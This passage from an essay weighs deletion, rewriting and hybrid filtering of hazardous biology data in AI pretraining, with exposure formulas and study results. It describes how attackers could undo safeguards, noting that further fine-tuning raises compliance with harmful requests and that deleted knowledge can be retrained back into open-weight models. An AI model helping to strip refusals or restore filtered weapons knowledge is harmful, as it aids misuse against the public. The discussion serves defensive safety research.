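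Controls on new data would also make filtering harder to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest filtered protein model for $47 to $79 of computing time, but they had the deleted sequences. An attacker who couldn't download the missing data would find this much harder. Controls come too late for data already on the open web because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out, nobody can recall that data.

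The levels rest on the assumption that models mainly learn abilities close to the information in their training data, but this could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models can generalise like this more widely, a narrow definition will leave too much in the training data.

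Another objection is that restricting data could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using early data on how it binds to human cells before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to judge COVID-19 significant before its scale was clear.

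This objection is weaker against a training filter, because virologists could still share the data with each other. But AI models would be less useful to them, and a developer would need a quick way to supply the missing knowledge, such as a search tool for approved users.

Scientists also need a way to challenge decisions. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Appeals are harder with a training filter, because virologists will probably never find out that the filter deleted their papers. A developer could publish the categories it deletes, but not the detailed list, and let scientists argue for restoring a category in the next model.

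Censors could also use these filters. *Position* (2026) argues that data filtering can be used to suppress targeted information, and that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. A written definition and outside reviewers would make abuse easier to spot, but the same software would work just as well with a list of political topics.

### The H5N1 precedent

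Scientists have argued before about whether to delete the hazardous core of a text and publish the rest. In December 2011, a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two papers on H5N1 bird flu without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The plan depended on giving the full text to researchers and health officials who needed it, but no workable system existed for deciding who qualified. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full that year.

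A training filter avoids much of that problem because it withholds the details from a model while scientists can still read the papers. The developer still has to decide who may use an unfiltered version. The dispute also shows that experts can disagree about whether a method is too dangerous to print, so a developer shouldn't expect them to agree on every item in the core.

Removal is also harder after publication. In 2011, two journals controlled the text, but once a paper is public, other papers may repeat its methods, and a filter has to find every copy and summary.

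### Finding the core by its content

Classifiers that judge subject matter already exist, and Chen and colleagues had the best results with a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They also tried a method that needs no written definition of harm. They fine-tuned a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any document x that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did:

L_ordinary(x) − L_canary(x) > threshold

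The canary model did worse than the fine-tuned classifier on the synthetic test documents. A developer would also have to guard the canary carefully because it is trained on hazardous text.

How much a filter catches depends partly on vocabulary. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, filtered three subjects out of web text with a simple classifier that read the first 512 tokens of each document. The classifier could cut Chinese text to 1% of its original amount and text about Rust, a programming language, to 3%, but astronomy only to 10%. Chinese has its own characters and Rust has its own syntax, while a page about astronomy can consist largely of ordinary words. A hazardous procedure written in everyday laboratory language would probably be harder to filter, as astronomy was. A classifier that read whole documents might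 catch more of it.

The filter also has to find where each passage to be deleted starts and ends. When Rathi and Radford labelled their training examples, they first marked the tokens most clearly about medicine, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker medical signal. This let them mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". *Mark, Don't Erase* scores whole sentences, but its threshold marked 40.5% of a collection of hazard-related biology text, which is far too much for a narrow core. A narrower filter could check whether each sentence contains an item on the experts' list.

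### Why deletion comes first

What happens to a document depends on both its content and its tone:

| | No core | Contains core |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tone | Keep it | Delete the passage and keep the rest |
| Harmful tone | Rewrite it | Delete the passage, then rewrite the rest |

A journal article usually needs no rewriting. If the core takes up most of a document, as in the bread post, deleting the whole document is simpler.

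The danger lies in the documents that the filter misses. Suppose that n documents contain the same fact and that the filter catches a share r of them. (This r is the filter's recall and is unrelated to R, the share of knowledge that survives rewriting.) If the developer then replaces each missed document with k rewrites, and each rewrite has a probability p of keeping the fact, the expected number of times the fact remains in the training data is

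n(1 − r)kp

The following numbers are only illustrative and assume 40 documents, a recall of 0.9, and a 0.8 probability that a rewrite keeps the fact.

| Treatment | Calculation | Remaining exposures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Rewrite everything five times, delete nothing | 40 × 5 × 0.8 | 160 |
| Delete, then rewrite missed documents five times | 40 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 | 16 |
| Delete, then leave missed documents alone | 40 × 0.1 | 4 |
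| Delete, then rewrite missed documents once | 40 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 3.2 |

If each document that escapes deletion is replaced by k rewrites, and a fraction p of rewrites keep a given fact, the model encounters that fact kp times as often. When p is 0.8, five rewrites per document quadruple its exposures to the fact, while one rewrite reduces them by 20%. A developer who doubts the filter should therefore rewrite each document only once, especially since presenting a fact in several genres can make it easier to learn.

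The figure of 16 is a worst case because it assumes that the developer rewrites all four missed documents, when polite ones would stay as they are. If only one of the four were hostile, its five rewrites would leave an average of four exposures and the other three documents would leave one each, for a total of seven.

Deletion should come before rewriting for practical reasons. The formula alone doesn't require this order, because a filter that caught 90% of the 160 copies after rewriting would also leave 16. But a rewriting model can't copy a quantity that has already been deleted from the text, and five versions in different genres are harder to search than one original. Rewriting may also remove the alarming words that would help the filter find the passage.

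### Rewriting the rest and checking the result

Most of Maini and colleagues' prompts told the rewriting model to keep all the core ideas. A hybrid pipeline should instead tell the model to keep the subject and the reasons it matters, and to add no technical detail. Even then, the model might use its own knowledge to fill in what was deleted, such as the 320 ml of water missing from a bread recipe.

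One precaution is to use a rewriting model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, perhaps an earlier filtered one. This might not reduce quality much, since Lee and colleagues got their most useful text from the rewriting model that had the least knowledge of the subjects.

The developer should still check every rewrite. Software could search each one for items on the experts' list, and a language model could judge whether someone could carry out the procedure from the text alone. The check should also cover advice that wasn't in the rewriter's input, such as a warning that explains how to avoid a mistake.

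If the check catches a share c of the rewrites that still contain the fact, the remaining exposures fall to n(1 − r)kp(1 − c). With c at 0.9, the 16 exposures become 1.6. This assumes the check is as good at catching text the filter missed as it is at catching other text. The same classifier run twice would mostly miss the same text both times, so the check should work differently from the filter.

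A developer can estimate r, p and c safely by planting invented details, such as oven temperatures for imaginary cakes, in a sample of documents and counting how many survive each step. Real hazardous quantities may be harder to find than planted ones, so these estimates would probably be optimistic.

It is less clear how much of a harmful document a model needs to see for the commentary to work. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left harmful documents in the training data and inserted short first-person reflections that judged the text by a written set of values. They also added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. A model that never trained on the harmful documents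 showed no such improvement, which suggests that deletion alone does little to reduce a model's tendency to make risky choices.

However, when the team trained a smaller model on the reflections but excluded the harmful documents from the loss, the model followed the written values only about as well as an ordinary model. The reflections may work best when the model also learns the text around them. A hybrid would remove far less than whole documents, but this result is a reason to keep the deletions narrow and to test whether the rewritten text still changes the model's behaviour.

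### Testing knowledge and disposition separately

A developer should measure the model's knowledge before training it to refuse, using questions that cover the core, the harmless science around it, and details that a model could infer from that science.

Measuring accuracy isn't enough to test removal, because a wrong answer can still help an attacker. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested a model after a procedure to remove hazardous knowledge, and the model answered only 8.4% of hazardous questions correctly. Yet on the 142 questions whose right answers would have been practically useful to an attacker, at least one of three AI judges flagged usable hazardous detail in 38.7% of its responses.

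A low score is also a poor guide to how easily someone could restore the knowledge. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom on a skill missing from their training. The scores predicted which model would learn the skill with less data only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a comparable model trained on the missing data would have performed was right 85% of the time. A developer planning to publish a model's weights should therefore retrain a copy on the deleted material and record how much text it needs to recover the knowledge.

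To assess a model's disposition, the developer should test refusals both before and after further training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on ordinary chemistry lessons, and compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 5% safety examples into the new training brought the rate back to about 2%, but an attacker with an open-weight model would leave them out.

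### Missed documents and inferred facts

Even a few missed documents can help a model learn the rest later. Marosi and Antal trained small models on chess games but excluded from the loss the moves that players made in check, when the king is under attack. Some models still trained on 3% of these moves. When the researchers restored the other moves to the loss, these models needed only a quarter as much further training to learn to play in check as models that had trained on none.

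The team also cut Rust code to 3% of its usual share of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. On a set of programming tasks, 18% of the model's answers compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. The filtered model then trained on the unfiltered data and closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that filtering delays a skill but that a generally capable model can learn it quickly once the data are available. It is less certain that the same is true of an isolated quantity in a protocol.

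A model may also infer what the filter removed. Suppose a developer deletes every mention of 320 ml of water. One page still lists the weight of the finished dough as 837 g, and another lists 500 g of flour, 7 g of yeast and 10 g of salt. Subtracting these ingredients from the total gives 320 g of water, or 320 ml. Neither page contains the deleted quantity, so a filter that looks for it would keep both.

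Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place with a meaningless label, "City 50337". No document named the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. When asked, the model correctly named the cities behind such labels 56% of the time on average, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning before its answer.

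The model had already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect the label with a familiar city. A deleted quantity would be new to it. The team's experiments with invented functions are closer to that case. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could state the rule, even one as arbitrary as "add 883". But the models in these experiments trained on thousands of regularly formatted examples, about 5,000 for each city, and a rare hazardous procedure would probably leave far fewer clues.

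Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer missing information during training in situations that matter for safety. That judgement is now more than two years old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in their tests. Newer models can also make the inference when a user asks a question, by reasoning in writing, even if they didn't make it during training. Rathi and Radford point out that this at least gives the developer of a closed model more text to monitor.

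*Under the Influence* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it shows that removing the obvious sources of a fact may not be enough to remove the knowledge. It removed the documents that supported a set of known facts and trained small models on the rest. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points with web text and 3.2 with Wikipedia. The test was multiple choice, so loose associations, such as a surname that suggests a nationality, may have pointed to the right answers. A quantity in a protocol offers fewer clues of that kind.

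Marosi and Antal express the contribution of the remaining data as a number, τ. If a model trains on a share f of the examples of a skill, its odds of getting an answer right, compared with a model that trained on all of them, are multiplied by

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

In chess, τ was about 0.15 for weaker models and 0.015 for better ones. With a tenth of the examples left (f = 0.1), a weaker model would keep 22% of the odds and a better one 11%. With none left, the weaker model would keep 13% and the better one 1.5%. The formula predicted the results closely for chess and country capitals but less well for other skills, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for weapons knowledge.

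Judging by the figures, deletion seems to leave a better model further behind its unfiltered equivalent. But better models also needed less data to catch up once the deleted examples were added back. As models improve, a filter can therefore look more effective in tests while becoming easier to undo.

### Lost science and retrieved documents

Deleting related material makes inference harder. When Marosi and Antal also excluded chess positions that taught a related lesson about protecting the king, τ fell by 63%. Excluding random positions lowered it by 19% or 33%, about the same as the share excluded. In biology, the related material is the science researchers want a model to know. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter harmed ordinary chemistry and biology most.

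Deleting passages reduces this loss but can't eliminate it. Troubleshooting advice is the hardest case, because the same sentence may help a student fix a harmless experiment or an attacker finish a dangerous one. A sensible rule would be to delete advice specific to the hazardous procedure and keep advice that applies across the field, even though a model could still apply it to that procedure.

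A developer could also keep the deleted text for a separate model. Rathi and Radford suggest adding it back through further training and giving the resulting model only to trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so this should cost much less than training a second model from scratch. The quick recovery in Marosi and Antal's experiments makes the plan more practical, but it would also help an attacker who had an open-weight model and the missing text.

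A model trained on filtered data can still use a deleted document if it appears in the prompt. The developer of a closed model can run the content filter on search results and uploaded files, and can let approved users bypass it. Users of an open-weight model can skip this filter, so the pipeline would help only against people who can't find the deleted documents.

### Comparing the hybrid with deletion or rewriting alone

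Rewriting alone does poorly in the exposure table because the rewriting model keeps most facts. A better version would tell the model to remove the core and would rewrite each document only once. If the model left the fact in 1% of cases, roughly the rate Jiang and colleagues reported for private information, rewriting all 40 documents would leave 0.4 exposures on average, compared with four for deletion with 90% recall.

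But this result assumes that all 40 documents reach the rewriting model. If the same filter chose which ones to rewrite, it would miss four, and the total would be 4.36. Rewriting the whole corpus would avoid this but take much more compute. The 1% figure is probably optimistic for quantities. A rewriting model that removes the core is already a hybrid, since it deletes the core and rewrites the rest in one step. When the rewriter keeps the core, the hybrid is clearly better for hazardous procedures.

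The hybrid has a smaller advantage over deletion alone. A developer using deletion well would remove only the dangerous passages and add separate text that teaches good behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, stories about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices a great deal without any rewriting of harmful documents. This approach is simpler than the hybrid and can't make extra copies of dangerous facts that a filter misses. It could leave hostile text around the deleted passages, but the developer could delete that too if it had little value.

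Rewriting is worth the extra work when the surrounding text has useful content that is hard to find elsewhere, or when a model learns to handle a subject better from commentary on real examples. A page that mixes extremist propaganda with an account of how a group recruits its members might be worth rewriting, but a forum post that contains only insults and a weapons recipe would not.

Keeping the hazardous knowledge might also make refusals more precise. In one test from *Mark, Don't Erase*, ordinary refusal training made a model refuse 97 of 166 virology questions from a general knowledge test. A model that had also learned the hazardous answers, under a special marker, refused only 33. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is a serious argument against deletion for a closed model with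 strong safeguards, but a much weaker one for an open-weight model, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

The experiment with invented recipes could help a developer choose between these approaches if it included one more version of the data, with the recipes deleted and unrelated stories about good behaviour added. If a model trained on that version refused as accurately as the hybrid and knew as much about harmless cookery, rewriting the surrounding text would not be worth the effort.
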